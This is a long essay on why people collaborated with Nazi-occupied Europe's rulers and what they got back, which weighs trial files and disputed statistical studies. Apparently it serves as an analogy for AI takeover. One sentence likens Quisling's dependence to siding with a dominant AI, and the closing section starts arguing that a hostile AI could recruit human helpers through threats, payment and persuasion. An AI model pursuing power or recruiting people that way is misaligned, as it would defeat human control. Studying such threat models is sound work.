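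Hydro was expanding into a new business, so bankruptcy is a weak explanation for its collaboration. In 1941 it joined the German chemical company IG Farben and a Luftwaffe company in a new firm, Nordisk Lettmetall. The three held equal shares (Andersen and Storeide 2016, *A Quest for Diversification*). Sogner (2024), in *A Disrupting Strategic Metal*, traces the wider project to a group of Scandinavian investors around the shipowner Tom Fearnley, who had planned before the war to expand Norwegian aluminium. Under the occupation, these investors were partly continuing an existing plan, now with the Luftwaffe as partner and customer.

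Hydro's foreign owners had less choice. A French group held about 64 per cent of the company, according to the Nuremberg judgment on IG Farben's directors (reproduced by the Mazal Library). The judges found that these shareholders gave up their majority only because Germany might otherwise have seized the plants.

The new factories never produced any aluminium. Bauxite was scarce, and in the summer of 1943 Allied bombers badly damaged the works at Herøya and killed many people, as Hydro's *1943 first taste of cold metal* describes. Equinor (2005) reports the historian Einar Lie as saying that Hydro's management distanced itself from IG Farben only at the end of 1943. After the war the Norwegian state confiscated the German shares and came to own about 47 per cent of Hydro, so the businessmen largely lost the new industry they had hoped to lead to the state.

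In France, some industrialists had got to know their German counterparts in the cartels of the 1930s, and Franck thought their admiration for German efficiency made them receptive to a Europe under German leadership. In June 1940 the Germans occupied the car maker Louis Renault's works at Billancourt, near Paris, and installed supervisors from Daimler-Benz. Over four years the company built about 34,000 vehicles for them. Renault said he had kept the factory open to save its machines and to stop Germany from deporting his workers. He died in custody in October 1944, before a court could judge this defence, and the state nationalised the company.

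Peugeot also built vehicles for Germany. In July 1943 British bombers missed its factory at Sochaux and killed more than a hundred people in the town. A British agent, Harry Rée, then persuaded Rodolphe Peugeot to let saboteurs into the factory in exchange for an end to the bombing. The family wanted to save its factory, which fits both the earlier deliveries and the later sabotage. Ford's French company claimed after the war that it had deliberately built fewer trucks than it could have. Low output is poor evidence for this, because shortages and air raids also held back factories whose owners were trying to produce as much as they could.

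### When every competitor complied

A steelmaker who refused an order on his own did little to hurt Germany, because the order went to another mill. He also risked losing his coal allocation, and perhaps his company. Accepting is therefore weak evidence of greed, since even an owner who hated the Germans and cared nothing for profit might have decided that refusing would harm only his own workers.

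This excuse is much weaker for Galopin. Refusal failed mainly because firms could not count on one another, and his committee existed to coordinate them. It coordinated production, but it could have organised a slowdown across whole industries. The Germans would have found that hard to break, since their military administration in Belgium never had more than a thousand officials. Galopin could reply that when Belgian industry refused together in the First World War, the Germans dismantled its factories. That was a serious argument in 1940, but it was less persuasive by 1943, when Germany was deporting Belgian workers anyway. Deliveries that year were still slightly higher than in 1942.

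Verhoeyen noted that acting together also protected the industrialists later, because the state could hardly prosecute all of them. Luyten found that Belgian prosecutors made economic collaboration a priority, but most of the people they convicted had broken with the consensus in their industry, started new lines of business or greatly expanded their business. This was a rough way to separate ambition from survival, and it suited the large firms that had set the consensus.

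### Taking over Jewish property

Owners did not have to buy a Jewish competitor's business to keep their own open, so these purchases are much better evidence of a profit motive than steel deliveries are.

In October 1940 the Germans ordered that Jewish businesses in occupied France be placed under non-Jewish administrators, and in July 1941 Vichy extended the policy to the whole country. The authorities eventually put some 50,000 businesses and buildings through this process, which they called Aryanisation. Vichy cooperated partly because it feared that German firms would otherwise get the property. That fear may explain the government's conduct, but it does not explain the conduct of the buyers or of the administrators, who drew fees from the firms they were closing or selling.

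Some buyers were competitors or speculators who wanted a bargain. Others were friends or employees of the owner who secretly held the business for him. Many possible buyers stayed away, especially once an Allied victory looked likely, because they expected to have to give the property back. In the Netherlands, German sales ledgers list more than 7,000 sales of Jewish-owned houses and land.

Belgium had about 7,700 Jewish firms, most of them small, and the Germans closed the great majority rather than selling them. Luyten notes that the Belgian offices that allocated raw materials helped carry out the measures in textiles, leather and diamonds. The remaining firms in a trade could gain from a closure without buying anything, because they got the closed firm's customers and a larger share of scarce materials. So more people gained than the number of buyers suggests.

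### Posts and careers

Dismissing Jews opened jobs that mattered to the people who filled them, but there were too few to explain why so many colleagues said nothing. The Dutch ministries suspended 2,500 Jewish employees in 1940, about one in eighty of the people who had filled in the declaration of descent. Vichy's first Jewish statute removed roughly 1,100 teachers.

In March 1941 the Germans ordered Belgian public officials over sixty to retire, which let the Germans and their allies replace many mayors and aldermen without accusing them of anything. By 1944 roughly half the municipalities in Flanders had a mayor from the VNV or a similar movement, and more than a quarter of Dutch municipalities had one from the NSB. Some of these men would never have become mayor in peacetime, but most had joined their party before it had posts to offer, so the job was often a reward for belief. In France,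 according to Durand's *Collaborations politiques franco-allemandes pendant la deuxième guerre mondiale*, the collaborationist parties were too weak to get their people into the administration until the very end. A Frenchman who wanted a government career had a better chance if he was loyal to Pétain.

Journalism offered quicker advancement, because many newspapers had closed or lost their editors. Durand writes that the occupier funded all the collaborationist papers in Paris to some degree. Franck dismissed writers such as Francis Delaisi as needy journalists who had found a new way to earn a living. In Brussels, collaborators restarted the daily *Le Soir* in June 1940 without its owners' consent. The paper soon hired Hergé, the creator of Tintin, whose previous newspaper had shut down. He needed the work, and the job brought him far more readers, since *Le Soir* sold around 300,000 copies.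 His strips were mostly adventure stories, but they helped sell a paper that printed German propaganda.

Dutch artists faced a choice more like the steelmakers'. From 1942 they had to join a Nazi-run chamber of culture to publish, exhibit or perform legally. About 42,000 people joined. Most of them were protecting a livelihood they already had, so membership alone is weak evidence of ambition.

### Denunciation for money and private ends

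Of all collaborators, informers usually had the most freedom to do nothing, because they rarely faced punishment for keeping quiet. People like Stella Goldschlag, whom the Gestapo had tortured, were exceptions. Some informers wanted a reward or a neighbour's flat, and others wanted to get rid of a business rival or an unwanted spouse. They could present a private grudge as public duty, so their letters are unreliable evidence of their motives. Historians have found far fewer letters of denunciation from France in the archives than the three million or more cited in popular accounts.

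The clearest case of denunciation for money comes from Amsterdam. In March 1943 the Germans began paying a bounty for each Jew in hiding, 7.50 guilders at first and later as much as 40. A group of about fifty Dutchmen under Wim Henneicke hunted Jews for this bounty. Most of them had worked for an office that made inventories of deported Jews' household goods, but that work was running out. According to the journalist Ad van Liempt, who studied their post-war trial files, they handed over between 8,000 and 9,000 people in about seven months. Many were NSB members and antisemites, so money was not their only motive, but they kept careful accounts of what the Germans owed them.

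## What collaborators received in return

Germany gave very little to the governments and movements that helped it, though most explanations of collaboration assume that it would give something back. Often it gave up nothing of its own in what it did give. Henneicke's men knew how much the Germans would pay for each person they handed over, but governments and parties had no set terms and usually helped first, hoping to get something in return later.

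### What France handed over

The armistice required France to pay for the German army occupying it. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) explains how this worked. Germany charged 20 million Reichsmarks a day, far more than the occupation cost. It also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by half or more, so the daily charge came to 400 million francs. French negotiators protested that Germany could buy the whole country with so much money. The Bank of France credited the money to a German account, and the Germans spent it in France on whatever they wanted.

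| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

These payments include goods that Germany bought on credit. The GDP figures leave out the black market, so the true shares were somewhat lower. Occhino and colleagues put the inflation-adjusted total at 111 per cent of what France produced in 1939. Germany's reparations bill between 1923 and 1931 came to 83 per cent of one year's German output, and Germany defaulted on it.

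Vichy could have let inflation erode the value of its payments to Germany. Instead, its finance ministers controlled wages and prices and sold bonds to absorb the new money, partly to protect French savers. This helped keep French goods cheap for the Germans. But the governor of the Bank of France, Yves Bréart de Boisanger, said that on purely financial grounds he would soon have demanded an end to the payments. He had held back because he wanted the two countries reconciled.

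France also gave up food and labour. In 1943–44 the French meat ration was 18 per cent of its pre-war level and the fat ration 31 per cent. By the autumn of 1943 about 1.4 million French people were working in Germany, more than half of them prisoners of war. French police also arrested Jews and resisters for the Germans.

The political scientist Peter Liberman found that Germany extracted income at a higher rate from Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway than from France. This is some evidence that keeping a government under Vichy helped France. But much of the high cost in Norway came from the size of the garrison, since Germany stationed more than 300,000 soldiers in a country of three million people.

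### What France got back

Vichy won its most substantial concessions in May 1941, when Darlan was offering Germany bases in the French empire. *New Agreement*, a newspaper report from that month, says Germany would let food, coal, iron and other goods cross the line between the occupied and unoccupied zones, as well as people whose relatives had fallen ill or died. The Vichy announcement did not mention what France had conceded. According to Defense Media Network's *The Failure of Collaboration*, Germany also agreed to release 6,800 skilled men from its prison camps, about one in two hundred French prisoners.

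The same negotiations reduced the daily payment from 400 million francs to 300 million. This concession was smaller than it looked, because Germany could not spend all the money it was receiving at that point. France also offered Germany shares in Polish and Balkan companies as part of the deal. In 1942, when the lower charge applied for nearly the whole year, Germany still obtained 157 billion francs, or about 430 million a day, by using up its earlier surplus and buying on credit.

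In December 1942 Germany raised France's occupation charge to 500 million francs a day. An earlier reduction had saved France 100 million a day for about nineteen months, or some 58 billion francs. For the next twenty months France paid 100 million a day more than the original charge, which cancelled the saving, although inflation had made each franc worth less by then.

Germany abolished the line between the zones in March 1943. By then its troops had occupied the south for nearly four months, so it no longer needed the line to put pressure on Vichy. It never granted the peace treaty that Vichy wanted most, because Hitler refused to discuss one until the war was over. By the end of 1943, Germany owed France about 119 billion francs for goods bought on credit. That December, Vichy's finance minister, Pierre Cathala, still insisted that Germany would one day repay its debts.

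### Three workers for one prisoner

Laval's *Relève* ("relief") scheme set explicit terms for exchanging French workers for prisoners. Spina (2019), in *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire*, shows that Laval made the first move. On 12 May 1942 he wrote to the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, offering French labour for the fight against Bolshevism. He then agreed with Fritz Sauckel, who ran Germany's labour recruitment, to begin with volunteers, although he knew he would later have to use compulsion. In June Hitler agreed to free 50,000 prisoners in return for 150,000 workers.

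Even on paper, three workers for one prisoner was a bad rate for France. The workers had to be skilled, while the prisoners were supposed to be farmers. Most French prisoners were already working, many of them on German farms, so in each exchange Germany lost one farmhand and gained three skilled workers. According to *War Workers for Germany*, a newspaper report of August 1942, Laval told a group of returning prisoners that 1.2 million of their comrades were still in Germany. To free them all at that rate, France would have had to send 3.6 million skilled workers, nearly a fifth of its pre-war labour force.

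Few people volunteered. Spina counts 50,000 departures in the summer of 1942, while the Musée de la Libération's *L'affiche de la relève* (2020) puts the number at 70,000. In September Vichy passed a law allowing it to conscript workers, and more than 250,000 left between October 1942 and February 1943. *France and its population confronted to the compulsory labor draft (1942-1945)*, Spina's doctoral thesis, puts the total sent under Vichy's labour laws at 600,000 to 650,000. About 100,000 prisoners came home under the Relève, many of them old or sick and of little use to Germany. Including the volunteers, France sent roughly seven workers for every prisoner it got back.

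In 1943 Germany offered a smaller concession, letting one French prisoner of war become a civilian worker for each new worker who arrived from France. About 221,000 prisoners accepted, which gave them wages and more freedom but kept them in Germany. The change also released some 30,000 guards for the front.

Germany probably would have tried to seize the workers without Vichy's approval, and Laval could argue that it would have succeeded, as it did in Belgium and the Netherlands. But Spina points out that people in France were unusually reluctant to disobey because the order came from their own state, under French law. Vichy's approval was therefore valuable to Germany, and Laval got little in return for it.

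### What Quisling, Mussert and the Belgian leaders asked for

The leaders of the collaborationist parties asked Hitler for some form of national independence within a German-led Europe, and he refused all of them. They might have expected better treatment than Vichy, since they wanted Germany to win.

Quisling wanted a peace treaty that would end the occupation and make Norway Germany's ally. He asked for one in Berlin in February 1942, less than two weeks after becoming minister-president, and Hitler put him off. That August, a few months after the teachers had defeated Quisling, Hitler had an official tell him that any negotiations would have to wait until after the war. Quisling also had to stop writing to Hitler directly and send his letters through Terboven, his main rival for power in Norway. In September 1943 Terboven announced Hitler's promise that a National Socialist Norway would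 be free and independent after victory. The promise did not require Germany to give up anything at the time. Quisling was still asking for a treaty in January 1945, after the German army had burned most of the houses in Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, to slow the Soviet advance.

Mussert sent Hitler his plan for a greater Netherlands in 1940. In December 1941 he swore an oath of personal loyalty to Hitler. A year later Mussert hoped to form a government, but Hitler only allowed him to call himself Leader of the Dutch People. Seyss-Inquart agreed to consult Mussert about some decisions but continued to make them himself.

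Hitler deliberately left Belgium's future open. The VNV never got a promise of a Flemish or Dutch-speaking state, and in August 1943 its leader, Hendrik Elias, stopped recruiting for the Waffen-SS, which was helping DeVlag undermine his party. Hitler settled the question in December 1944 by annexing both halves of Belgium as German provinces. He put DeVlag's leader, Jef Van de Wiele, at the head of the Flemings and Degrelle at the head of the Walloons. The Allies held nearly all of Belgium by then, so the two men had little territory to govern.

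Flemish families did receive one large benefit, and it was more than French families got from two years of Vichy's negotiations. By early 1941 Germany had sent home most of Belgium's Dutch-speaking prisoners of war, while some 65,000 other Belgians, nearly all French-speaking, stayed in the camps until 1945. But Hitler had ordered the releases in the summer of 1940 because he considered the Flemings a Germanic people, and the Flemish nationalist VNV had done little for him by then.

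### Nationalists and volunteers in the East

Germany treated eastern nationalists worse. The Lithuanian government that took office during the rising of June 1941 wanted Germany to recognise it as an ally. The Germans kept its intended prime minister, Kazys Škirpa, under house arrest in Berlin, ignored his colleagues and set up their own civil administration. The ministers stopped work on 5 August. When some of their supporters protested, Germany banned the organisation behind the rising and sent its leader to Dachau.

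The Ukrainian declaration of independence in Lviv promised close cooperation with Hitler's Germany. The Germans demanded that Bandera and his prime minister, Yaroslav Stetsko, withdraw it, and arrested both when they refused. On 1 August 1941, Germany attached the region around Lviv to occupied Poland. Bandera and Stetsko spent much of the war in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. Germany released them in the autumn of 1944, after losing Ukraine, because it wanted Ukrainians to fight behind Soviet lines.

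Andrei Vlasov, a Soviet general whom the Germans captured in 1942, offered to lead a Russian army against Stalin. For two years the Germans used his name mainly on leaflets urging Soviet soldiers to desert. Himmler met him only in September 1944 and then let him form two divisions. Germany was willing to offer collaborators like Vlasov more as its position got worse, but by then it had little left to give. The Soviet authorities hanged Vlasov in 1946.

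Western SS volunteers also got less than recruiters had promised. Recruiters told Norwegians that they would fight in Finland, but the SS sent their legion to the front outside Leningrad. In 1943 the SS dissolved the national legions and moved many of the men into larger divisions under German command. Recruiters had also raised the prospect of farms in the East, but Germany never held the land securely enough to distribute it.

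### Why Germany paid so little

Germany could please Vichy only by returning part of what it had taken, such as prisoners or money, and it could not bargain with prisoners it had already released. It would also have gained little in return, because the French payments were probably already the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact", according to Occhino and colleagues, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly (2008).

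Collaborators also competed with one another. Abetz supported Doriot and Déat in Paris, which reminded Vichy that Germany had other Frenchmen to choose from. The SS backed Mussert's rivals in the Netherlands and DeVlag in Belgium. A leader who held out for better terms had to expect a rival to offer the same help in return for less.

The most committed leaders could not credibly threaten to leave, either. By the summer of 1940 Quisling was so hated in Norway that only the German army could keep him in office, or even alive, so Hitler did not need to reward him to keep his loyalty. A person who had openly sided with a dominant AI might depend on it in much the same way, whatever it had promised.

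Hitler's aims also limited what collaborators received. In July 1941 he met senior officials to plan the future of the Soviet lands. According to notes by his secretary, Martin Bormann, he complained about a Vichy newspaper that had called the invasion a war for all of Europe. He took this to mean that other countries expected a share of the gains, which he intended to keep for Germany. He also said that only Germans should ever carry weapons in the East. He later let others carry weapons when his army ran short of men, but he still did not share power.

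Some German officials thought it was a mistake to offer collaborators so little. Abetz wanted real concessions for France, and the ministry for the occupied East proposed autonomy for the Baltic nations. Hitler rejected the Baltic plan early in 1943, just as Germany was calling up Latvians and Estonians for the SS. More generous terms might well have brought Germany more soldiers and fewer partisans. But Hitler had invaded the Soviet Union largely to colonise it, so an independent Ukraine would have defeated much of the purpose of the war.

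### Where collaboration did pay

Germany was more generous when it needed something it could not get as well by force. Denmark is the main example. Its food exports earned it a milder occupation and helped it keep its own government until August 1943. But Germany did not really pay for the food. Denmark's central bank paid the farmers and charged German accounts, which were about eight billion kroner in debt by 1945, so Denmark financed the occupation itself.

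Similarly, in late 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, agreed to exempt workers in certain French factories from being sent to Germany. He wanted the factories' output, and the exemption protected far more people than the Relève had brought home.

Individuals often did better than governments because they wanted smaller things. Germany could easily grant a ration, a job or an exemption from labour service, often by handing over something it had taken from somebody else, such as a dismissed Jewish official's post. Quisling never got his treaty, but he lived in a mansion in Oslo. Degrelle got medals from Hitler and a lot of publicity. West Germany later gave disability pensions to wounded foreign volunteers, and a few Belgians and Dutchmen were still drawing them in 2019.

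### The bill after liberation

When the Germans left, many collaborators lost what they had gained. The table gives rounded figures for the purge in four countries. Historians' counts vary, especially for France.

| Country | People or cases investigated | Punished by the courts | Share of population punished | Executed after trial, excluding Germans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 93,000 | 46,000 | 1.5% | 25 |
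| Netherlands | More than 300,000 | 65,000 | 0.7% | About 35 |
| Belgium | 405,000 | 53,000 | 0.6% | About 240 |
| France | More than 300,000 | 95,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

Norway punished the largest share of its people, partly because it made membership of Quisling's party alone an offence. Most of those it punished paid a fine or lost civil rights, and fewer than half went to prison. In France, about half of those convicted received "national degradation", which took away their right to vote and barred them from public office and several professions. French ministries also disciplined more than 20,000 employees.

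The French courts' figures leave out most of the killings. Resisters and local crowds killed about 9,000 suspected collaborators without a proper trial, most of them before or during the liberation. Historians' local surveys do not support the totals of 100,000 or more that Vichy's sympathisers later claimed. Crowds also shaved the heads of perhaps 20,000 women, many of them accused of sleeping with Germans. There were far fewer killings in the other three countries after the Germans left, though the Dutch interned well over 100,000 suspects in 1945, and guards in some camps beat and starved prisoners.

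A Norwegian firing squad shot Quisling in October 1945, and a Dutch one shot Mussert the following May. Belgium commuted the death sentences of Elias and Van de Wiele and eventually released both men. Degrelle escaped from Norway by plane in May 1945, crash-landed on a beach in northern Spain and lived in Spain until he died in 1994.

For many others the punishment was shorter than the courts had intended. France held about 40,000 people for collaboration in 1945 but only around 4,000 at the start of 1951. Parliament passed amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953, and by 1956 only 62 were still in prison. Norway freed its last imprisoned collaborator in 1957. Belgium also released most of its imprisoned collaborators early but never passed a general amnesty, which Flemish nationalist parties continued to demand for decades.

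## What trial files and statistics reveal about motives

Much of the evidence about why people collaborated comes from their trials. Hundreds of thousands of people had to explain themselves to the police or a judge, nearly always after Germany had lost and when the wrong answer could bring severe punishment. Some economists and political scientists have tried to avoid relying on this testimony by comparing what people did in different towns.

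Historians disagree about which motive mattered most partly because they are counting different things. Habit and the need to earn a living look more important when they count everyone who collaborated, because clerks, policemen and factory workers far outnumbered party members. If they count the worst crimes, belief and greed matter more, since many of the men who shot or hunted Jews had volunteered to do it. Motives also overlapped within one person. An NSB member might have become a mayor in 1942 because he believed in the party and also wanted the salary. If either reason would have been enough on its own, it makes little sense to ask which one was decisive.

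### What defendants said

Defendants gave the reasons most likely to help them. Where judges accepted compulsion as an excuse, it made sense for defendants to claim they had been threatened. A man who had obviously volunteered was better off claiming misguided idealism than admitting greed. Courts also recorded acts more carefully than reasons, because they had to prove the acts.

Such testimony is most useful when it hurts the person giving it, or when a document from before the liberation supports it. Some of the best evidence doesn't depend on testimony. Henneicke's men left records of their bounties, and Danes voted by secret ballot in 1943.

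The Central Archive of Special Jurisdiction, at the Dutch National Archives in The Hague, is one of the largest collections of trial material. It contains the files of people whom the Dutch authorities investigated for collaboration. Interrogations, witness statements, party membership cards, confiscated letters and diaries, and pleas for mercy fill nearly four kilometres of shelves. On 2 January 2025, after restrictions on access had expired, the project Oorlog voor de Rechter ("War in Court") put an index of about 425,000 names online. The project had also planned to publish scanned files, but the Dutch data protection authority objected because they contain sensitive details about victims, witnesses and people who might still be alive.

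Being listed in the index does not establish guilt, since only about a fifth of these people ever appeared before a court and many had done nothing worse than join the NSB. The index also doesn't record motives, so historians have to read the files themselves, as Damsma and Schumacher did for party members in Amsterdam and Van Liempt did for Henneicke's group. Both studies predate the index and cover particular groups. A random sample from the whole archive would better show how common each kind of case was, though it would still rely on the defendants' own accounts.

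### Friedrich Weinreb

The Dutch writer Ian Buruma chose three people with unreliable life stories for *The Collaborators* (2023). Felix Kersten was Heinrich Himmler's masseur, Yoshiko Kawashima was a Manchu princess who spied for Japan, and Friedrich Weinreb was a Jewish economist in the Netherlands. The historian Jan Lanicek, who reviews the book in UNSW's *Why do people collaborate with the enemy?*, notes that only Weinreb collaborated because he thought he had to in order to save his life. But the wish to survive does not explain everything Weinreb did.

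In 1942 Weinreb began telling Jews who faced deportation that he could put them on a list for a train out of the occupied Netherlands. They paid him for a place, but there was no train. He was not yet working for the Germans. After they arrested him, he cooperated with the SS and the Gestapo, informed on Jews and resisters, and offered places on another useless list. Almost none of the people who had paid him survived through his help. There were also allegations that he had sexually exploited women who came to him for protection.

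Fear of death explains Weinreb's cooperation after his arrest well, but the first list poorly. Money explains that list better, and so does Buruma's suggestion that Weinreb had decided to "play God". Lanicek allows that Weinreb may also have believed he could outwit the SS. Lanicek still finds Buruma too lenient, because the scheme lasted so long and took so much initiative, unlike a denunciation made in a moment of terror.

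A Dutch court sentenced Weinreb to three and a half years in prison, and a higher court later increased the sentence. In 1969 he published memoirs claiming he had tricked the Gestapo to save Jews, and many Dutch readers believed him. In 1976 an official inquiry concluded that he had betrayed many people and largely invented the rescue story. Kersten similarly claimed after the war that he had talked Himmler out of deporting the whole Dutch population.

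### Towns whose men served under Pétain

*Heroes and Villains* is a 2023 economics article about France by Julia Cagé, Anna Dagorret, Pauline Grosjean and Saumitra Jha. It tries to measure how far Pétain's prestige as a war hero led people to collaborate, without relying on what any of them said.

In 1914 most French infantry regiments recruited from a particular district, so Cagé and colleagues could match each of France's 34,947 municipalities to one or more regiments. During the Battle of Verdun in 1916, the army rotated regiments through short spells at the front. Those that served there between 26 February and 1 May were under Pétain's command. The high command rotated regiments according to military needs, regardless of where the men came from, so which ones served under Pétain was roughly random. About half the municipalities had a regiment that did. These municipalities had voted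 much like others in the same department in the 1914 election.

To measure collaboration, the economists used a 2,106-page list of 95,314 names from 1944–45. According to the 2020 working paper, French military intelligence compiled it under Paul Paillole, who had hunted German spies for Vichy. It includes about 18,000 members of Déat's RNP, 15,000 members of the Milice and 5,000 people who worked for the Gestapo.

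Municipalities whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun had about 7 per cent more collaborators per head than others in the same department. There was no such difference for municipalities whose regiments had fought at Verdun under other generals or had served under Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the other great French hero of the First World War. The municipalities linked to Pétain had not lost more men, so heavier casualties are an unlikely explanation.

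The working paper then tests whether money could explain the difference. The increase was of broadly similar size for political parties, paramilitary groups, German organisations and economic collaboration, and it also appeared among women and people born after 1914. If the reason were that Pétain's old soldiers had profited from his regime, the extra collaborators should have been mainly economic ones and men old enough to have served at Verdun.

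This makes it unlikely that favours to veterans caused the difference, but it is a weak test of greed in general. Only 1,550 people on the list were economic collaborators, so the list leaves out most of the people who did business with the Germans. Gestapo agents and full-time members of the Milice were also paid, so the result could have looked much the same if money had attracted people to all four kinds of collaboration.

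The working paper also tests whether people joined because those around them were joining, using data on 13,297 collaborators who no longer lived where they were born. If they had only copied their neighbours, their birthplace should not have mattered, but both birthplace and current home did. Municipalities linked to Pétain had more collaborators among newcomers of every origin, and the increase was largest among newcomers born in other municipalities linked to him. Cagé and colleagues conclude that people took their values with them when they moved, although local influence also played a part.

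But people often move only a short distance, and neighbouring towns usually belonged to the same recruiting district. A town linked to Pétain would therefore tend to have more newcomers from other towns linked to him, whether or not those newcomers collaborated. The test does not adjust for this, so it gives only slight support to the claim about values.

The economists Cagé, Grosjean and Jha prefer an explanation that combines loyalty to Pétain with self-respect. They argue in *The influence of heroic networks* that the veterans' own standing as heroes depended partly on his. If Pétain was a traitor, having served under him was less of an honour, so his veterans had more reason than other people to stand by him. This could explain why people from these towns were still joining the Milice and the Waffen-SS in 1944.

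Darnand, the head of the Milice, had served at Verdun under Pétain and later received a medal from him. Two days before his execution in 1945, he wrote to de Gaulle that the "only mistake" of his men was "to have been faithful to a great soldier". He may have meant it, but he was also pleading for men who were in prison or in hiding, and loyalty to Pétain sounded far better than an oath to Hitler. De Gaulle had also fought at Verdun under Pétain, so that experience did not determine which side a man took.

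### The objections to the Verdun study

French historians criticised the working paper before it appeared in a journal, pointing out that by 1916 the regiments no longer consisted mainly of men from their home districts. They looked at infantrymen from the Châteauroux recruiting district who reached military age in 1914 and died by the end of 1916. Only about 10 per cent of these men were in the local regiment, the 90th, when they died. Of the 90th's dead from the same age group, only about 10 per cent came from Châteauroux.

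The historians also doubted the list. The working paper says the list included every member of Doriot's party, the PPF, but the list names only 9,403 of them, and estimates of the party's membership run from 40,000 to 50,000. Paillole had left his post by the end of 1944, and the historians found no sign that he was behind the document. Even the writer who first publicised the list described it as a collection of odds and ends that somebody might have altered.

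The economists replied that the mixing of regiments strengthened their result. If they had matched many soldiers to the wrong towns, the difference between the towns would look smaller than it was, so the true effect of serving under Pétain must be larger than 7 per cent.

The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that random errors of this kind make a real effect look smaller on average, but they also make it harder to distinguish the effect from chance and from other differences between regions. A statistically significant result is then more likely to exaggerate the effect or even show it in the wrong direction. Gelman added that the towns linked to Pétain form large blocks on the map, so the data amount to far fewer than 35,000 separate observations. The list covers only a fraction of French collaborators, and its compilers may simply have found more of them in some places than in others.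 He would not take the collaboration data very seriously.

In *Back to normal* (2024), the sociologist David Weakliem accepts the data but objects to the statistical models, and he reruns the analysis. One of the models treats each person's decision to collaborate as independent of everyone else's. But people in a small town recruit their friends, so collaborators tend to cluster. The negative binomial model allows for this clustering. The table converts the estimates into percentages.

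| Model | Estimated difference in collaborators | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (the economists' main model) | +7% | +3% to +11% |
| Poisson (their check) | +21% | −2% to +50% |
| Negative binomial (Weakliem) | +9% | −1% to +21% |

Weakliem's range would be even wider if he had calculated it as cautiously as the economists calculated theirs. In *Back to normal, part 2* (2024), he adds that 80 per cent of the municipalities had fewer than 1,000 people, so most could provide very little information. In about half the departments, either nearly all the municipalities were linked to Pétain or nearly all were not, so comparing municipalities within those departments provides no evidence about his influence.

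The 7 per cent figure is therefore too uncertain to show that loyalty to Pétain drew people into collaboration. The economists' evidence on voting is better because election results cover everyone who voted. Municipalities linked to Pétain moved to the right between the wars. In 1936 he gave a newspaper interview attacking the left two days before the second round of an election, and the Socialist vote in those municipalities fell by about 7 per cent compared with the first round a week earlier. Weakliem's criticism does not apply to these results, but the problem of mixed regiments does. Voting for a conservative in 1936 was also very different from joining the Milice.

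### Resistance on either side of the demarcation line

*Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (Ferwerda and Miller, 2014) compares resistance on either side of the line between the German-occupied zone of France and the zone that Vichy governed. Less resistance under Vichy would suggest that many people went along with the occupation because their orders came from a French state.

They used regression discontinuity, which here means comparing places within a few kilometres of the line. Northern and southern France differed in many ways, so comparing the whole of each zone would prove little. Close to the line, the land and the people were much the same on both sides, but in 1940 the government was different. If sabotage rises or falls abruptly at the line, the change of government is probably the cause, unless something else that affects sabotage also changes there.

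Ferwerda and Miller found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They argued that Vichy had won over the groups it gave power to, mainly on the right, while the groups it excluded were more likely to fight.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the two sides of the line also differed in their railways. The Germans had drawn the line partly to keep strategic railways on their own side, and the Resistance wanted to sabotage railways above all. Within 20 kilometres of the line, the average municipality in the occupied zone had nearly three times as much double-track railway as the average one on the Vichy side. Kocher and Monteiro then separated municipalities with double-track railway from those without. The table gives the average number of acts of sabotage per municipality within 20 kilometres of the line, using Ferwerda and Miller's counts.

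| | Occupied zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With double-track railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Without double-track railway | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The amount of sabotage depends very heavily on the railways and hardly at all on the type of government. Much closer to the line, the occupied side had somewhat more sabotage even after accounting for the railways. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few municipalities, a modest effect could easily go undetected. Ferwerda and Miller had also left out municipalities that the line crossed, because they could not tell on which side an attack had happened. That removed 89 per cent of the municipalities within 2.5 kilometres, which are the most important ones for their method.

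The timing also raises doubt, because roughly two-thirds of the sabotage on these railways seems to have happened after the Normandy landings. By then, German troops had been on both sides of the demarcation line for a year and a half. Vichy's officials may still have had more influence in the south, but the two zones differed much less in whether their rulers were native or foreign.

Kocher and Monteiro's reply removes the main statistical support for the claim that native rule reduced resistance, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Sabotage is also an imperfect measure of what people wanted, because a village that hated the Germans might have no railway to blow up, and saboteurs might come from somewhere else.

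### The claims that hold up

The claim that domestic politics shaped the choice between collaboration and resistance in France has better support. French historians spent decades recording wartime events on about 160,000 file cards, and *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* describes how Monteiro and Kocher turned the violent events into a database. A preliminary finding is that the strength of local extremists on the left and right shaped the intensity of both German repression and French resistance. The Verdun working paper also found that, within each department, municipalities that had voted more heavily for the left or the right than for the centre in 1914 had more collaborators on the list. Neither result would be convincing by itself, but both fit Kocher and colleagues' earlier argument that collaborators and resisters were often fighting each other over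 France.

Some claims about other motives hold up even without defendants' testimony. Party records and the volunteers for the Eastern Front show that some collaborators acted from conviction, but not that most did. The dates are consistent with many politicians in 1940 betting that Germany would win, but not with late recruits to the Milice doing so. The death toll in the camps shows what Soviet prisoners had to fear, but not how many also hated Stalin. The bounty hunters and the buyers of Jewish businesses clearly acted from greed, but how common greed was elsewhere remains uncertain.

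Historians can show from office records that routine administration helped Germany a great deal, but it is much harder to tell from them why people helped. A registrar would have filled in the same card whether he was afraid, indifferent, thinking of his pension or hoping to protect people by staying in his job. The last motive is especially hard to verify, because so many officials claimed it after the war and it usually didn't require them to do anything differently at the time.

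## The case that a dominant AI would find collaborators

People who expect a dominant AI to find human helpers reason that each of the six motives led somebody in occupied Europe to collaborate, and they assume an AI would threaten, pay and persuade people at least as well as human conquerors have. Their argument does not depend on how common each motive was. Nobody is publicly known to have knowingly helped a hostile AI gain power, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how people treat AI is relevant only to whether the same motives would lead people to do so.

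### Threats, gifts and rivals
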